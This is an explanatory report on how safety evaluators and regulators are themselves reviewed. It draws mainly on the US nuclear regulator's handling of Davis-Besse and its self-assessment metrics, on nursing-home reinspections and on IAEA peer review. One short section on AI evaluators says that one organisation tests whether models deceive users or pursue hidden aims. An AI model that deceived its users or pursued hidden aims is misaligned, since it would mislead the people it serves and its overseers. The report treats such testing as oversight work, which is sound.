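# Reviewing the Reviewers: Periodic Assessment of Safety Evaluators and Oversight Bodies

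## What is reviewed, and why evaluators need reviewing

Most people cannot judge for themselves whether a nuclear plant, a nursing home or an AI model is safe, so they rely on organisations that can. An oversight body is an organisation, usually public, that supervises the safety of other organisations and can require them to act. Evaluator is a wider term for any organisation that tests or inspects a product, system or company and reports what it finds, with or without legal powers. A third-party evaluator neither developed nor buys what it tests. A periodic review is an assessment of the evaluator or oversight body itself, carried out at set intervals by any reviewer.

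Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, shows why evaluators need reviewing. On 7 March 2002 its owner, FirstEnergy, found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through all six inches of the lid's carbon steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining that was not designed to hold pressure and was already bulging. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had inspectors permanently stationed at the plant, but its own investigators later concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years.

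The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, spent eighteen months investigating how this could happen. Its report, *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), shows that the inspectors had a striking amount of evidence. Unexplained leakage from the cooling system had historically run at about 0.06 gallons a minute or less, but after a repair in 1999 it stayed between 0.15 and 0.25. Before 1998 the air coolers in the reactor building seldom needed cleaning; between late 1998 and May 2001 FirstEnergy cleaned boric acid off them 28 times. A company official said he had shown one inspector a report with photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The inspector did not remember them, and told GAO that he would not have thought them significant anyway. All this time the NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer. After it introduced colour-coded ratings in April 2000,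 it gave Davis-Besse only green, the best rating.

In fairness to the NRC, the plant shut down when it did because the regulator had asked for an inspection of the tubes that pass through the lid, after another plant found cracks in its own tubes. The NRC expected cracks but not a hole. Someone who looked only at the ratings in January 2002 would have wrongly concluded that the plant was safe and the regulator competent.

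Whether the plant is safe and whether its regulator can still judge that well are separate questions, and the NRC treated them separately afterwards. One panel dealt with the plant, and its checklist included a new lid and repairs to the company's safety programmes. A separate task force examined the NRC's own processes and made 51 recommendations, mostly about how the agency inspects, communicates and spots new technical problems. More green ratings could not have answered the second question, because they came from the process in doubt.

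### Kinds of review, and kinds of decline

In a self-assessment, a body periodically reviews itself against criteria set in advance, as the NRC does when it scores its reactor oversight programme on measures it has chosen. In a peer review, the reviewers come from similar bodies. For example, inspectors from several foreign nuclear regulators might spend two weeks studying how the NRC inspects. In an external audit, the reviewer is an organisation that does not answer to the body under review, as when GAO studied the NRC. GAO's study and the task force both came after the hole, and neither was periodic.

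*Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, notes that reviewers inside a company that builds AI have better access to the relevant material than outsiders but may be more forgiving. The same probably holds for an inspectorate that examines itself.

Periodic reviews can check for decline, and two kinds matter most here. The first is method drift, a change over time in how an evaluator measures or judges, so that the same case would get a different result. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for example, NRC inspection reports in 1999 mentioned the leakage, boric acid and rust. From the spring of 2000, new rules limited the reports to matters of more than minor significance, and the reports stopped mentioning these symptoms, although the plant's condition had not improved.

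Method drift isn't always careless or bad. In *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, Jin and Lee (2013) used six years of records to show that Florida's restaurant inspectors detected 11 percent more violations when the state gave them a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible ones. The new method was presumably better, but anyone who read the totals without knowing about the device would have concluded that the kitchens were getting dirtier.

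Independence drift is a growing influence of the evaluated party on what the evaluator examines, finds or publishes. A regulator has this problem if it gives a plant's owner a little more time every year because shutdowns are expensive. A similar concern arose at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The NRC wanted the tubes inspected by the end of 2001 and had drafted an order to shut the plant down. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March, and they settled on mid-February. The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, blamed the delay largely on staff concern about what a shutdown would cost the company. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised that finding, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. Even if the inspector general was right, the finding shows influence on only one decision. To call it drift, a reviewer would need evidence that the owner's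 finances had counted for less in earlier decisions of the same kind.

Drift also differs from an original defect, which can make an evaluator miss a problem even if nothing about the evaluator has changed. The NRC's rating system had no direct measure of safety culture (whether an organisation really puts safety ahead of production), so the ratings could not show that FirstEnergy's had decayed.

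A reviewer can find drift by comparing the evaluator with its own past, for instance by having it rerun a reference set (a fixed collection of cases) every year or two. This test won't reveal an error that has stayed constant. A bathroom scale that has always read two kilos light, for example, would pass. Finding a constant error requires an outside standard, such as a known weight in the case of the scale.

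### Why an evaluator's mistakes stay hidden

An evaluator cannot calculate its miss rate (the share of real problems present in the cases it examined that it did not report) from its own records. For example, when an inspector reports a problem that does not exist, the plant's owner objects, somebody checks, and there is a file on it. But if the inspector misses a real problem, the paperwork looks the same as it would for a safe plant.

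Reviewers can check an evaluator's work by re-performance, which means separately redoing a sample of it. In the United States, state inspectors survey nursing homes on behalf of a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Federal inspectors then resurvey a few of the same homes and compare results. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) covers 976 of these second inspections over six years. In about 15 percent of them, the federal team found at least one serious deficiency, meaning actual harm to residents or immediate jeopardy, that the state team had not cited. In about 70 percent, the federal team found at least one uncited deficiency that had only the potential for more than minimal harm.

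GAO warns against projecting the 15 percent figure onto all state inspections, because the homes were not a representative sample. The figure is the share of inspections that missed at least one serious problem, not the share of serious problems missed. Many homes presumably had no serious problem to miss, so the share must be higher among those that did. Fifteen percent is high, given that state inspections cited about one home in five for serious deficiencies in 2007.

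Accidents eventually expose a bad evaluator, but they are rare. GAO described Davis-Besse as the most serious safety issue to face the country's commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island in 1979, and even there the lining held.

A clean safety record is weak evidence that a regulator is good. Suppose a good regulator oversees a hundred plants, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year. The chance of a decade with no accident at any plant is about 90 percent. If the regulator gets so much worse that the risk rises tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, that chance is still about 37 percent. An accident-free decade is therefore only about two and a half times as likely under the good regulator as under the bad one. Most declines that a reviewer would want to catch are much smaller than tenfold, and a clean record is even weaker evidence against those.

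That leaves the people who were inspected, who have little reason to report a missed problem. A nursing home whose inspector overlooks a serious deficiency may escape fines or a stop on payments for new residents. Since the home will complain mainly when an inspector is too harsh, an evaluator that learns from complaints will tend to become lenient. The residents would have every reason to object to a missed deficiency, but most never find out about it.

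The evaluated party often supplies much of the evidence as well. In its reply to GAO, NRC (2004) stressed that plant owners are responsible for giving it complete and accurate information, and that what FirstEnergy told it in 2001 did not match what the task force later found. The complaint is fair, but it does not explain much of the delay in finding the damage. According to the task force, accurate information might have led the NRC to the damage a few months sooner, but the corrosion had been going on for years.

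### Four things a review can examine

Reviewers can most easily check whether an evaluator has the resources and procedures to do its job, because they can count staff and read manuals. A staff list for the NRC's regional office, for example, would have shown that the post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of the 12 months from June 1997 and again from September 1999 to May 2000. It is harder to tell how much such vacancies matter. GAO was not certain that inspectors would have followed up the warning signs even with every post filled.

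The reviewer next checks whether staff followed the procedures. This is harder because it requires evidence of what people did, which may not exist. When the NRC let Davis-Besse keep running into 2002, it used guidance written for changes to operating licences. GAO could not determine whether the agency had applied that guidance properly, because the agency had not clearly recorded the basis for its decision. Reviewers can also observe the work directly. Federal inspectors observed state inspectors in nursing homes 4,023 times in the six years that GAO studied. But people may well work more carefully when they know they are being watched.

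Staff can also follow a procedure faithfully and reach the wrong answer. The NRC's limit for unexplained leakage was one gallon a minute. After the 1999 repair, Davis-Besse leaked at most a quarter of a gallon a minute, so an inspector who let it pass was applying the limit as written.

To check whether an evaluator's judgments were correct, a reviewer needs a second set of judgments to compare them with, though the second set can also be wrong. Getting it means repeating the evaluation, which takes more resources than observing it; there were about four federal observations for every federal reinspection. Conditions at the inspected site also change between visits. CMS came to require the second visit within 30 working days, although the law allowed two months, so that both teams would see roughly the same nursing home.

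Observing inspectors at work costs less than repeating their inspections, but it can't fully replace reinspection. In nine states, at least a quarter of the reinspections found serious deficiencies that the state had missed. In six of those states, federal observers had also rated the state's inspectors worse than the national average at investigating and at weighing what they found. The results of the two checks are related, but a reviewer who relied on observation alone could have overlooked the other three states.

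The last thing to examine, and the one people care about most, is whether safety improved. The obvious measure is the number of problems found, but it is unreliable because the evaluator produces it. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) looked at five large states where reported serious deficiencies had declined significantly. Federal reinspections there showed that state inspectors were still missing serious deficiencies in 8 to 33 percent of the cases checked, so the decline could reflect better homes, laxer inspectors, or both. In the same period, one state found serious deficiencies in about 6 percent of its homes and another in about 54 percent, and the care is unlikely to have differed that much.

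Even a perfect measure of safety would not show how much an inspector contributed to it. A care home's safety also depends on staffing, money, management and residents' health. To say that the inspector made the difference, a reviewer has to estimate what would have happened without one. Checking a staff list is much easier, so reviewers may be tempted to stop there.

### The evaluators of AI models

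All of this applies to a newer group of evaluators, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two of the best known, METR and Apollo Research, are private. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can complete on its own. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive their users or pursue hidden aims. Neither has legal powers, and both depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

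The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tests the most powerful models before release. It cannot compel anyone to submit a model, so its access depends on developers' consent. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. In October 2026, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the institute had "once again" been given access to major US models before release.

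The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and it has worked through voluntary agreements with developers. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

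Unlike the other four bodies, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can, through the Office, demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that break the rules. In this report, the Office counts as an oversight body and the other four count only as evaluators.

Some doubts about how to judge such organisations have come from the companies they test. At a workshop in October 2024, Lama Ahmad, who led red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) at OpenAI, pointed out that there was no clear framework for telling which third-party evaluators are trustworthy, and in what areas (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

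## Setting criteria and measures: the US nuclear regulator's self-assessment

In 2000, the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, its system for inspecting and rating operating nuclear plants, and it has had a written method for judging its own inspections since then. Staff have used it almost every year to check whether the system works. The rules for this check are in Chapter 0307 of the agency's inspection manual, *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Program* (2022). An appendix, *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics and Data Trending* (2023), lists 17 metrics with their pass marks. Anyone designing a periodic review of an evaluator could borrow a lot from these two documents, but they have a serious gap because none of the 17 metrics counts problems that inspectors missed.

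### From goals to pass marks

The Reactor Oversight Process has four official goals: to be objective, risk-informed, understandable and predictable. These words are too vague to check on their own, so the chapter defines each one. For instance, the process is predictable if more than one person can follow it and reach the same conclusion. The agency also has five principles (independence, openness, efficiency, clarity and reliability), and staff look for things they can count under each one.

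Metric O-1, for example, measures openness by the number of late inspection reports in a calendar year, because people who live near a plant can't follow what inspectors find there if the reports come out months late. Up to 10 late reports is green, 11 to 20 is yellow, and more than 20 is red. For every metric, the appendix also lists who supplies the data, which rule the requirement comes from and which goals it serves, so readers can look up why the NRC collects each number.

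A green result needs no further attention. A yellow result needs a closer look, and possibly action, before it gets bad enough to fail. After a red result, staff must find the causes and either plan improvements or justify why the result doesn't indicate a real problem. These colours are easy to confuse with those the NRC gives to problems at plants, where green means very low safety significance and white, yellow and red mean increasing significance.

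Setting numerical thresholds in advance was an improvement. In 2010, the criterion for many metrics was to "expect few occurrences, with a stable or declining trend", and the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics* for that year contains two verdicts that are hard to reconcile. The agency departed three times that year from its Action Matrix, the table staff use to decide how strongly to respond to a plant's results. Staff wrote that this spike was not a trend, but failed the metric anyway to stay consistent with earlier years. They passed another metric, which counted reactors whose results worsened abruptly, because the 2010 total was within the historic range, even though the count had spiked at the end of 2009. Both verdicts may be defensible, but nobody could have predicted them from the criterion. Today, three departures from the Action Matrix are automatically rated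 yellow.

A more serious worry is that the headquarters division running the Reactor Oversight Process also sets the thresholds for assessing it, with advice from the four regional offices that do most of the inspecting. The same division analyses the data and writes the report, so it could easily choose thresholds it already knows it will meet.

Publishing the appendix gives some protection, because outsiders can see in its revision history when a metric changes. In June 2023, for example, staff dropped a metric on how promptly the agency posts plant data and narrowed another, which still covers notices of public meetings but no longer covers the summaries. Neither change looks suspicious, but a reader comparing the number of green ratings across years should check that the list of metrics is the same.

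### What happens when

The programme has three elements. In the first, staff report the 17 metrics every year. Every month, they also look for trends in other data that have no pass marks, such as inspection hours and the number of findings per region. Each year they audit one of the four regions, in rotation. The audit team checks whether the region meets each requirement on a standard list, then examines one or two subjects in depth.

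The second element covers rule changes and the NRC's own conduct. When the commissioners who head the agency approve a significant change to the Reactor Oversight Process, staff must state what data they will watch and for how long. Afterwards they report whether the change worked and had side effects. Recording the choice of data beforehand makes it harder to pick flattering data later.

The NRC must also examine itself after serious problems at a plant. A team sent to investigate a serious incident must consider whether the agency's own actions before and during the event were timely and adequate. If a plant's results put it in Column 4 of the Action Matrix, where Column 1 is the best, the inspectors sent there must also review how the NRC had been inspecting and rating the plant. When such a review leads to recommendations, staff must check within four years what became of them.

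The third element consists of deeper studies. Every three years, staff choose one area that shows signs of weakness and study it. Every fifth year, once all four regions have had their audit, staff review the whole baseline inspection programme, the inspections that every plant gets however good its record.

The reviews after serious trouble are the most direct check on whether inspectors overlooked something, but they are rare. In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, a paper from the agency's top staff official to the Commission, Gavrilas (2025) counts only two plants that had fallen even to Column 3 since 2016. A plant reaches Column 4 only if inspectors have already found its problems or its own performance data have shown them. If a decline goes undetected, the plant stays in Column 1 and nobody reviews the NRC's work there until something fails.

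### Four metrics up close

An inspector who works at the same plant every day may come to see its oddities as normal or become friends with its managers. Metric I-2 therefore requires every resident inspector (one stationed permanently at a plant) to spend at least one week a year inspecting somewhere else. The metric is green if there are up to three failures across the country, yellow if there are four or five, and red if there are six or more. The NRC counts failures by post rather than by inspector, and a post passes automatically in any year when a new inspector takes it. That is sensible for one year, but a post that changed inspectors every year would always pass.

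One week a year is not much, and I-2 measures only whether the week took place. To find out whether it helps, staff could compare what visiting inspectors find at a plant with what the resident inspectors found there in the same months. The NRC's *Calendar Year 2018 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Report* also lists a related metric on the "rotation policy", which presumably limited how long an inspector could stay at one plant. The 2023 list has no equivalent.

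Metric I-3 tracks whether line managers make the required annual site visit to review the objectivity and performance of each fully qualified inspector who works mainly at plants. Its thresholds are the same as for I-2. The metric counts only completed reviews, so it would be green even if managers visited every inspector and concluded that half of them had grown too close to the plant's owner. The NRC could publish how many reviews led to a correction, although managers who knew this might become reluctant to find fault.

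R-1 covers the colour ratings the NRC gives to problems at plants. When inspectors find a problem that may rate worse than green, staff work out how much risk it added. An independent auditor then reads the file and decides whether the rating is "reasonably justifiable". R-1 itself is scored green if there are no discrepancies, yellow if there is one, and red if there are two or more.

In the 2010 version of this test, the auditor had to be able to reach the same colour from the file, and the target was 90 percent. Staff sampled eight of that year's 14 serious findings, and all eight passed, as had every sample since 2005. The present version is stricter in that it covers every potentially serious finding and a single failure means losing the green rating. But the auditor now only has to find the result reasonable, which is an easier standard to meet. Two auditors could disagree over whether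 a fault should be rated white or yellow and each still consider the other's answer reasonable. The official goal of predictability requires them to reach the same conclusion, which the old version tested.

R-1 also begins late in the process. It covers only problems that the NRC has already told the plant's owner may be worse than green. If an inspector wrongly classifies a dangerous fault as trivial, the auditor never receives the case.

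R-3 counts findings that the NRC withdraws, usually because the plant's owner disputed them. Up to three a year is green, four or five is yellow, and six or more is red. A finding also counts as withdrawn if the dispute changes its colour or severity. Findings withdrawn because of information the NRC could not have had at the time don't count, which seems a fair way to treat the inspector.

This is a reasonable check on whether inspectors can back up what they write, but it doesn't detect problems they fail to report. Suppose inspectors write 300 findings in a year and withdraw six of them. R-3 is red. The next year they become timid, write 100 and withdraw two. R-3 is now green, because the threshold is a count rather than a share of the findings. An inspectorate that reported nothing would get a perfect score. An evaluator that adopted R-3 without a second metric for missed problems would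 reward caution, adding to the pressure already created by complaints from the people it inspects.

### Does any metric count a missed problem?

The full list is short enough to check.

| Metric | What staff count | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-1 | Whether the agency completed the year's baseline inspections | Yes | – | No |
| I-2 | Resident inspector posts with no week at another site | 0–3 | 4–5 | 6 or more |
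| I-3 | Inspectors and examiners with no annual on-site review by a manager | 0–3 | 4–5 | 6 or more |
| I-4 | Inspectors, examiners and risk analysts who are not fully qualified | 0–3 | 4–5 | 6 or more |
| I-5 | Resident inspector coverage | 95% or more | 90–95% | Under 90% |
| O-1 | Late inspection reports | 0–10 | 11–20 | Over 20 |
| O-2 | Late assessment letters to plants | 0–2 | 3 | 4 or more |
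| O-3 | Sites with no annual public meeting or similar event | 0 | – | 1 or more |
| O-4 | Notices of public meetings sent on time | 95% or more | 90–95% | Under 90% |
| E-1 | Late follow-up inspections at plants with problems | 0–1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| E-2 | Special one-off inspections completed on time | 95% or more | 90–95% | Under 90% |
| E-3 | Potentially serious findings with no final rating after 255 days | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4 or more |
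| C-1 | Web pages checked every quarter | 90% or more | 80–90% | Under 80% |
| C-2 | Inspection procedures reviewed in the past five years | 95% or more | 90–95% | Under 90% |
| R-1 | Serious ratings that an auditor cannot justify from the file | 0 | 1 | 2 or more |
| R-2 | Departures from the Action Matrix | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4 or more |
| R-3 | Findings withdrawn or re-rated | 0–3 | 4–5 | 6 or more |

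The first 14 measures show whether the agency had the people it needed and did its work, mostly on time. Only the last three concern the quality of its decisions. R-1 and R-3 cover problems that inspectors reported, and R-2 covers what the agency did about a plant's known results. None of the 17 covers a problem that no inspector noticed.

The list can help prevent missed problems. I-4 and I-5 draw on the recommendations of the task force that studied Davis-Besse, where a key post had been vacant, and an unqualified or absent inspector surely misses more. But an agency could be rated green on every measure while its fully trained, punctual inspectors overlooked the same kind of corrosion at every plant.

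In 2010 the NRC had a metric that came closer, though the current list has nothing like it. It counted reactors that moved more than one column down the Action Matrix in a quarter, on the idea that a plant should get worse gradually enough for inspectors to step in. Eight reactors had done so between late 2009 and mid-2010. Staff then questioned whether the metric was useful, because they had never expected the process to prevent such jumps. Their doubt was reasonable, since one bad fault can appear without anyone having missed a warning. Six of the eight reactors were at two sites with three reactors each, and at each site a single yellow finding had moved all three. Even so, someone could have reviewed each jump to see which were avoidable.

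The NRC also surveyed its own staff. The share who agreed that baseline inspections identified the issues that matter for risk rose from 73 percent in 2002 to 94 percent by 2010. This is at least the right question to ask, but inspectors are poorly placed to know what they have missed. In 2015 the agency rewrote its metrics to rely on data it already had, which made them more objective but also limited them to what its databases contained.

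Those databases may hold enough data for a rough measure of misses. Gavrilas reviewed the 84 findings worse than green from 2015 to 2024. About 65 percent had either revealed themselves, for example when equipment failed, or come from inspections after an event, follow-up of plants' own event reports, or certain checks by resident inspectors. The rest came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. The 65 percent is not a miss rate, partly because it includes the resident inspectors' checks, which are successes. But for each fault that revealed itself, staff could determine whether an inspector had examined that equipment in the previous two years and whether the fault would have been visible. The count would omit faults that are still hidden, but it would give a minimum, which the present list lacks.

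### The results for 2024 and 2025

The NRC usually does well by its own measures. Two metrics were yellow and two red for 2022, partly because of the pandemic, and two were yellow and none red for 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Releases 2023 Reactor Oversight Process Self Assessment Results* (2024), a law firm's summary. For 2024, Aird's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2024* (2025) reported 16 green metrics and one yellow, I-5, because resident offices at nine plants were staffed below 90 percent.

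The results got much worse in 2025. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reported 12 greens, two yellows and three reds. The reds were for completing the baseline inspections (I-1), sending resident inspectors to other sites (I-2) and issuing reports on time (O-1). The yellows were for qualifications (I-4) and resident staffing (I-5).

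Aird, whose branch runs the self-assessment, attributes all of these except resident staffing to the government shutdown in the last quarter of 2025. He does not consider them a sign of decline and expects the four metrics to return to green in 2026. Resident staffing had improved a little, with seven offices below 90 percent, down from nine.

The explanation is plausible. Funding lapsed on 1 October, and the NRC worked on a limited basis, using leftover money, through 12 November. Six weeks is a lot to lose when the year's work is due by December. I-1 also has no yellow rating, so a small shortfall counts as a failure. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026 confirms that the shutdown left some inspections undone.

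Staff losses may be another cause. According to that status report, 357 people left the agency and 72 joined between October 2025 and June 2026. Of the departures, 289 came in the first six months, which include the shutdown. These figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how many inspectors left. The improvement in resident staffing also makes this explanation less likely. But specialists from the regional offices carry out baseline inspections too, and a shortage of them would not affect I-5.

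Staff could settle much of this by checking dates. They typically collect the metrics data every quarter, so they should know where each metric stood on 30 September. If 18 reports were already late by then, the shutdown explains only the last few. For I-2, they could check how many of the inspectors who missed their week had booked it for October or November, and how many such visits normally fall in those months. They could also compare regions. All the regions lost the same six weeks, so one with far more failures than the others probably has some other problem.

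The 2026 results will also test Aird's prediction, but the NRC has been shrinking its baseline inspection programme, and a smaller programme is easier to finish. A green for I-1 in 2026 would therefore be convincing only if the agency also published how many inspections it had to complete each year. Whatever caused the 2025 failures, plants missed inspections they should have had.

### The suspension

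By the time these results came in, the NRC had suspended part of its self-assessment. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to speed up the deployment of nuclear power. Section 507 required the agency to report on how it could make its oversight and inspections more efficient. Staff argued that this report overlapped with the self-assessment, and the Commission approved their request to suspend parts of the assessment for 2024 and 2025.

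According to Aird, staff no longer had to write the annual self-assessment report to the Commission or hold the yearly meeting at which senior managers review the results. The Commission's own meeting on the subject was also suspended, as were two annual reports on nuclear materials and decommissioning. In exchange, the Commission required staff to make as much of the remaining self-assessment work public as possible, and to determine whether the suspended activities were duplicates and how to do them more efficiently when they resumed.

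The metrics continued in both years, and the regional audit continued for 2024, covering Region III. The auditors concluded that the region was carrying out the process effectively, and made four recommendations to the region and eight to headquarters. Headquarters leads these audits, so it is a good sign that most of the recommendations were for headquarters. Aird's summary for 2025 mentions no regional audit. The rotation may explain this, since staff reviewed the whole baseline programme that year instead.

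The case for the suspension is that the same people would otherwise have studied the same process twice. The review that replaced the self-assessment was also more thorough than a normal year's work. Gavrilas called the planned review the first integrated one since the process began in 2000. The NRC had also suspended the self-assessment before, for 2014, to improve the programme, which it then redesigned in 2015.

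The case against is that the two exercises have different purposes. The self-assessment is meant to determine whether the Reactor Oversight Process is meeting its goals, while Congress asked how to make it more efficient. In May 2025, President Trump pushed further in that direction with Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise the process "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". Reviewers with those instructions will naturally look for inspections to cut, and although they could also look for problems that inspectors are missing, nobody had asked them to do so.

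The outcome matched the instructions. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026) proposed changes that, together with earlier ones, would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent. A typical two-reactor site was getting about 2,012 hours a year. In March 2026 the Commission approved revisions on the staff's recommendation, while keeping a smaller version of one team inspection.

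King's evidence that plants have become safer is fairly good. Precursor events, faults or incidents that raise the risk of a serious accident, have fallen by about 60 percent over 25 years. Scrams, or emergency reactor shutdowns, have roughly halved since the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. Neither count depends much on inspectors' judgment. King also cites a 70 percent drop in findings worse than green. This is weaker evidence, because findings depend on how hard inspectors look and where the agency sets its thresholds. He acknowledges that changed thresholds for security findings account for some of the drop.

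The Commission cannot use improvements in plant safety to measure how many problems inspectors miss, though. Staff also looked at how many findings each inspection procedure had produced, but a procedure may produce few findings either because the equipment is sound or because the procedure is bad at detecting problems. To their credit, staff also considered the risk of not inspecting each area.

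The suspension probably did little harm for 2024, because nearly all the metrics were green and anyone could read them. For 2025 it looks like a mistake, because three metrics were red, the agency was losing staff, and it was preparing the largest change to its inspections since 2000. The commissioners should have questioned staff about the red metrics at a meeting. Instead, Aird summarised the results in one paragraph of a three-page memo to the acting director of his own division.

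The chapter still requires staff to check later whether a change of this size has worked, and the answer will depend largely on the data they choose. Fewer hours of inspection will almost automatically produce fewer findings, so a drop in findings would not show whether plants had become safer. The ratings have also changed. Under rules that the NRC put into effect in spring 2026, a plant with three white findings in one area stays in Column 2 instead of moving to Column 3. Better measures would be scrams, precursor events, and the share of serious faults that become apparent before an inspector finds them.

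The NRC's *ROP Evaluation* page, updated in late May 2026, lists a metrics report and a summary for 2025 but no Commission paper or meeting. The suspension covered only 2024 and 2025, so the full report should return in 2027 with the results for 2026. The Commission's meeting is less certain to return. Gavrilas's paper proposed holding it separately only when a plant is doing badly enough to qualify. The NRC names several parts of the paper that the Commission approved in January 2026, but does not mention this proposal.

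In 2013, on the Commission's instructions, an internal group assessed the Reactor Oversight Process independently of the annual self-assessment. One of its recommendations, to change the self-assessment so that it gathered better feedback, helped to shape the 2015 redesign. According to the NRC, such internal independent evaluations are "no longer an explicit aspect" of the programme, although staff may carry one out when they think it appropriate. Unless the Commission orders one, the staff therefore decide whether their own work is evaluated in this way. GAO and the agency's inspector general can still investigate on their own initiative, but the most recent outside evaluation on the NRC's list dates from 2021.

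## Choosing who reviews, and how often

At the NRC, staff choose the criteria for reviewing their own inspections, collect the data and write the conclusions. Other possible reviewers are staff from similar regulators, a government auditor such as GAO, or a supervisor whose only job is to assess regulators. These reviewers differ in what they know, what they can see, what they cost and how freely they can report bad news.

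### Four possible reviewers

The best argument for self-assessment is that insiders know where to look. An inspector knows which procedures colleagues skip when they are busy, and a visitor probably won't learn that in two weeks. Insiders can also open most files without asking, and they are already on the payroll, so they can repeat the assessment every year. But insiders who report an embarrassing result have to keep working with the people it embarrasses.

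Peers know the work almost as well, and they have seen it done differently. Someone who has always inspected pumps one way may not realise there is another until a foreign inspector asks about it. Peer review can also take fairly little staff time. According to the NRC, 20 foreign experts spent two weeks reviewing it in 2010. That is 40 weeks of work, less than one person does in a year, not counting preparation. But peers usually come by invitation, and they may expect the host's staff to review them one day.

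A state auditor has the strongest claim to independence. GAO works for Congress, so the NRC could not cancel the investigation of Davis-Besse or rewrite its conclusions. State auditors can also examine bodies that have few real peers. For example, the European Court of Auditors reviewed the European Commission's work on nuclear safety and concluded that the Commission had met its responsibilities but could update the legal framework and its own guidelines (*Commission met its nuclear safety responsibilities under Euratom Treaty*). However, state auditors cover the whole of government, so they have to learn each technical field as they go and may not return to it for years.

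A dedicated supervisor could build up that knowledge and carry out reviews on schedule, even when nothing had gone wrong. Australia created one in 2021, the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA). It assesses APRA, which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, and ASIC, which supervises companies and financial markets. According to ifa's *New authority to keep a close eye on corporate watchdog*, the government argued that members of parliamentary committees often lacked the expertise to assess the two regulators, and that the national audit office examined them only ad hoc. Lian (2021), in *Financial regulators ASIC, APRA to be regulated by new authority*, reported that FRAA had three part-time members and A$7.7 million in funding over three years. A supervisor with only two organisations to oversee risks growing too close to both.

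The choice of reviewer should depend partly on which kind of decline they are looking for. Peers are probably best at spotting method drift, since they can tell a sensible change of method from a bad one. How well they spot independence drift depends partly on whether they face the same pressures as the evaluator they are reviewing. A nuclear inspector from Finland doesn't depend on American plant owners, but AI evaluators all depend on the same few developers, so a peer may be just as reluctant to annoy those developers as the evaluator under review is.

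### How a peer review works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international standards for nuclear safety, runs a peer review for regulators called the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) describe the whole process, which usually starts two or three years before the reviewers travel.

A government has to request the review, although the IAEA may suggest it. The country then assesses itself by answering questions based on the IAEA's safety standards. The questions cover both whether the right rules exist and whether people use them. The self-assessment can take nine months or longer and ends with a plan for fixing the problems it found. The IAEA wants all of this at least two months before the visit. If the material is too poor, the IAEA can postpone the visit as a last resort.

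The IAEA recruits a team, typically of 12 to 21 experts. Most are regulators from other countries. Nobody from the host country may join, though the host has a say in who leads the team. Each reviewer studies part of the host's self-assessment and sends written first impressions at least two weeks before the visit.

The visit lasts 9 to 15 days. Reviewers read documents, interview staff and watch the regulator at work, including on inspections. They also talk to the companies it regulates, preferably without the regulator in the room. The team leader tells the hosts at the start that the visit is not an inspection or audit, and the atmosphere is meant to be friendly. The host's liaison officer joins the team's daily meeting. The officer's presence probably prevents misunderstandings, but it also means reviewers discuss their doubts in front of the organisation they are reviewing.

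The team reports its findings in three categories. A recommendation means that the country falls short of an IAEA requirement. A suggestion is a way to improve, and a good practice is something other countries might copy. The country can correct factual errors but can't renegotiate the recommendations. After 90 days the IAEA publishes the report unless the country asks it not to.

Two to four years later, a smaller team returns for a follow-up mission. It marks each recommendation and suggestion as open, closed, or closed because the country has made enough progress to be trusted to finish. If the team has new criticisms of an area the first team covered, it must base them on the standards available at the time of the first visit. Otherwise, a regulator could seem to get worse just because the standards had become stricter. Ideally, the country invites another full mission ten years after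 the first.

The 2010 review of the NRC produced 2 recommendations, 20 suggestions and 25 good practices, and five experts returned in 2014. A mission to Britain in October 2019 produced 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*. These counts are a poor basis for comparing the two countries' regulation, because the mission to Britain had a full scope and involved several public bodies, while the 2010 team spent most of its time at the NRC. The IAEA warns against ranking regulators by these counts. For similar reasons, a fall in one country's count between two missions would be weak evidence of improvement.

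Follow-up reviews can also run late. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024) dates the return visit to January 2024, more than four years after the first. According to the guidelines, follow-up may be less effective after four years.

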